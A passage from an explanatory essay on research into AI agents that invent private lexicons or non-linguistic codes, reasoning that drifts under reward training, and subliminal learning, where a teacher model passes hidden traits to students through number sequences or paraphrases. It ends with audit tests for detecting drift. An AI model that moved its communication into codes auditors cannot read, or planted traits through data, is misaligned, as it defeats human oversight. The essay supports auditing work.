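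Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school maths problems, using either the reward or human worked solutions. Other models then guessed each model's answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. The reasoning of Llama and Gemma was harder to follow after reward training, even at similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears when a model has to learn something new. Three models are too few to establish this. Llama and Gemma models trained on the same reward from different random seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning than those trained on human solutions, so each run seems to have drifted differently.

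### Models that write their own lexicon

Language models can also depart from English on request, without any change to their weights. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models play a referential game with ten pictures, which were flags, photographs or computer-generated scenes of simple solids. They prompted the sender to invent a concise language for those pictures. The sender wrote a list of words with definitions, then used it to describe the target within a length limit. The receiver either got this list or made its own from the same pictures.

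GPT-4o, the most successful of the four models, wrote about eleven entries per list, roughly one for each picture. "Lionblade", for example, meant a lion holding a sword. Some entries were defined using others, such as "snarp", which meant a "zorp" (a matte cylinder) close to a "plok" (a small cube).

GPT-4o pairs using invented words found the target flag 89% of the time with descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% using ordinary English. Invented words also did better on photographs. But the character count excludes the lexicon, and if the sender has to transmit eleven definitions, the whole exchange is far longer than one English description. Inventing words saves effort only if the agents reuse them, and in this experiment the pictures changed every round.

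Outsiders had more difficulty. A GPT-4o receiver that didn't know about the invented language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the scenes of solids. Fifteen people also tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's descriptions, without the lexicon:

| Description | People | GPT-4o as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| English, up to five words | 85% | 97% |
| One word from the invented language | 43% | 71% |

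Part of this drop comes from the shorter descriptions. When the researchers asked for five-word messages that outsiders would find hard to follow, people's accuracy was 31%.

An auditor who obtains the lexicon can read these messages, but the lexicon contains only what the sender wrote about its words. To check an entry, the auditor can replace "Lionblade" with another word from the lexicon and see whether the receiver picks the flag expected from the lexicon.

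### A code with no words at all

Agents can also communicate complicated information without using any human vocabulary. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained a speaker network that receives a few examples of a rule for changing coloured grids, such as "rotate, then recolour", and sends eight symbols from a set of 32. A second network, the executor, receives only the symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule. The speaker learns only from the executor's success, although Capone first separately trained the part that perceives the examples.

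On three-step rules not covered in training, the executor produced the whole grid correctly 15.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% when the messages were lists of continuous numbers instead of symbols. The symbols clearly mattered, since a mismatched message cut the share of correct cells from 81% to 36% on two-step rules kept out of training.

The order of training mattered too. When Capone mixed rules of all lengths from the start, the speaker sent nearly the same message every time, and success on the new three-step rules fell to 2.3%. Adding a reward for messages that vary with the input raised success to 15.0%. A small pretrained language model showed the same collapse in a pilot, so prior knowledge of English didn't prevent it.

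An auditor would struggle to translate the successful code. It grouped many rules under a few labels, and these groups had little relation to how people describe the same kinds of rule in English. The symbols also did not work like reusable words. The speaker's usual message for a single operation reappeared in only 4% of its messages about pairs containing that operation, compared with about 1% by chance.

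Even so, a new executor could learn the code. After training on messages from the unchanged speaker, it solved 11% to 12% of the new three-step rules, compared with 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages. Capone calls the code public because another network can learn it, but a person still can't read it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A message can also affect a model in ways unrelated to its meaning, if the model trains on it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any outputs that referred to the trait, then trained a student copy of the same model on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more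 often than the original model.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with cats in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a Qwen student named cats 91.1% of the time. The rate was 3.1% before training and 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no preference.

Another experiment tested whether the teacher and student need the same initial weights. A small teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and it had extra outputs that had not been trained for any task. The student learned to match those extra outputs using only random noise as input. It then recognised 75.2% of digits if it had started from the teacher's initial weights, but 9.5%, about what guessing would give, if it had started from different ones.

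The reason is that the teacher's lesson is a change to particular weights. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start, and let J record how strongly each weight affects the extra outputs. In Li and colleagues' approximation, which assumes that d is small, the student's first step is η J Jᵀd, where η sets its size. We can measure how far this step points in the teacher's direction by multiplying it by d:

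dᵀ(η J Jᵀd) = η ‖Jᵀd‖²,

which is never negative. Take two weights and one extra output, with d = (0.2, −0.1), J = (1, 0.5) and η = 0.5. The student's step is (0.075, 0.0375). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the total is still positive, at about 0.011. Many such steps can add up to a large change. A student with different initial weights gets no such guarantee, because the same weight may do a different job in its network.

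A large language model can pass on a preference through number sequences, strongly to related models and weakly to others. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen students trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats 57% to 80% of the time. A Llama student trained on the same data named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000.

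Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it requires LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Feng and colleagues found that the effect is stronger with LoRA but doesn't require it. With 25,800 examples, a student model gave cats as its answer 3% of the time when all its weights were trained and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA setting. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also passed on the preference for cats strongly.

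Nief and colleagues also trained a student with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but it did so in only 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. An auditor who tested only with the Qwen prompt would have missed the trait.

Ordinary sentences can have the same effect. Gisler and colleagues had animal-loving teacher models paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and kept only the paraphrases that a language-model judge rated as faithful. Student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, but the effects for three other animals were weak or absent. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the paraphrase experiment with tigers and a Llama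 model, and traced the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. An auditor could look for such a direction by comparing a model's activations before and after training.

This doesn't make "dolphin" a hidden meaning of the sentences. The effect appears only when a model trains on the text, so tests on a receiver with fixed weights can't detect it. If developers plan to use agents' logs as training data, the auditor also has to test a model trained on them.

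### Three tests for ordinary words

In a paraphrase test, the auditor has another model reword each message, delivers the new version to the receiver and measures success. Mismatched messages give the floor:

share kept = (paraphrase − mismatched) / (original − mismatched).

Suppose the receiver succeeds 90% of the time with the original messages, 70% with paraphrases and 20% with mismatched messages. The original messages then add 70 percentage points over mismatched ones, and paraphrases keep 50 of those points, or 71%. The missing 29% may have depended on the exact wording, or the paraphraser may have dropped a detail. The auditor can check by paraphrasing human-written messages and giving them to the same receiver. If paraphrasing lowers success just as much for these messages, there is no sign of a private code.

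Messages can pass a paraphrase test even when the agents use words in unusual ways. The paraphraser could leave "punk" unchanged, and the receiver would still take it to mean "child". A faithful paraphrase can also preserve the unusual meaning of a whole phrase. If the agents say "near the door" for everything on the left, "close to the door" may work just as well. If the messages will later become training data, the auditor should avoid using a paraphraser related to the models that will train on them, since paraphrasing can introduce a trait as well as remove one.

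A fresh-reader test gives the message to a model that has never trained with the sender, along with the same candidates the receiver sees. If the original receiver does much better than the fresh reader, the sender and receiver may share a convention. But the fresh reader may also be less capable, so the auditor should first check how well it does with human-written messages. A fresh reader can also do well despite a drifted word by using the rest of the sentence. One of Lee and colleagues' drifted messages began "a punk sitting", and a reader could find the right picture from "sitting" alone. Testing candidates that differ only in who is sitting would expose the problem.

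GPT-4o interpreted its own invented words much more accurately than people did, so a related model is a poor substitute for a human reader. The auditor should also test the fresh reader without any practice. Capone's new executor succeeded only after thousands of training steps. This shows that the messages contained information about the rules, but not that they had any public meaning.

The third test checks whether a word's use in one task predicts its use in another. The auditor writes a definition from the first task, such as "'child' means a young person", uses it to predict what the receiver will do with the word in the second, and then swaps the word to test the prediction. Capone's comparison of single operations with pairs is a small version of this test, on which the code did badly. Human words also change with context, so the auditor should compare the error rate with that of human-written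 messages. A word could still pass if the agents misuse it in the same way in both tasks, or misuse it only when given a prompt that neither task includes.

### Training symbols to match human concepts

Developers can train agents to keep human meanings instead of looking for drift afterwards. Lee and colleagues' photograph reward does this for words that name visible things, but it helps much less with a word like "permission". The benefit of teaching agents single concepts first, as in the CTD experiments, depends on the form of the input.

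Another approach is to include people in the game. Carmeli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, in which games between people and language models led to more human-like conventions. They also cite work by Vaduguru and colleagues, who trained models to succeed while keeping messages short, which encourages partners to develop shorthand. The shorthand can save a regular human partner time, but someone who reads the log later may not understand it.

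Another method refreshes the language by passing it to new learners. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) used a version of this method for agents that first learn natural language and then train on a task. But transmission alone may not preserve meanings. In an older experiment that Capone reanalysed, people learned a 27-word artificial language from one another, and within ten generations only two to five words were left. Many more survived when the experimenters removed words with several meanings from what each person learned.

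Where human examples exist, they are the most direct guide. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, Llama and Gemma were correct more often when trained to imitate worked solutions than when trained with the reward (32% against 23% for Llama, 24% against 12% for Gemma), and their reasoning was easier to follow. Qwen did better with the reward (79% against 63%). Developers who want models to solve problems that people can't may have no worked solutions for the models to imitate.

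### Is human language worth keeping?

The best argument for having agents use human language is that it gives outsiders a standard for checking messages. If an agent writes "the valve is closed", an engineer can look at the valve to check whether the message is true, without first working out what the words mean. A new agent or a person can also replace the receiver with little training. Invented codes have neither advantage, even when the agents use them consistently.

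Keeping messages in readable language has drawbacks that vary by task. English messages can be longer, and they leave out some details of a model's internal state, though tests of latent messages have often found little benefit from keeping those details. Penalties for unreadable language seem to have made DeepSeek's model less capable, but similar constraints improved Lee and colleagues' translators.

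False reassurance is a bigger problem for an auditor, because a fluent log may not prompt the investigation that a garbled one would. Rewarding agents for fluency alone can remove the obvious signs of drift while leaving the changed meanings in place. Developers should therefore keep human language where people have to supervise the agents, and repeat the paraphrase, fresh-reader and cross-task tests after each round of training, because agents may now use a word differently than when it last passed.
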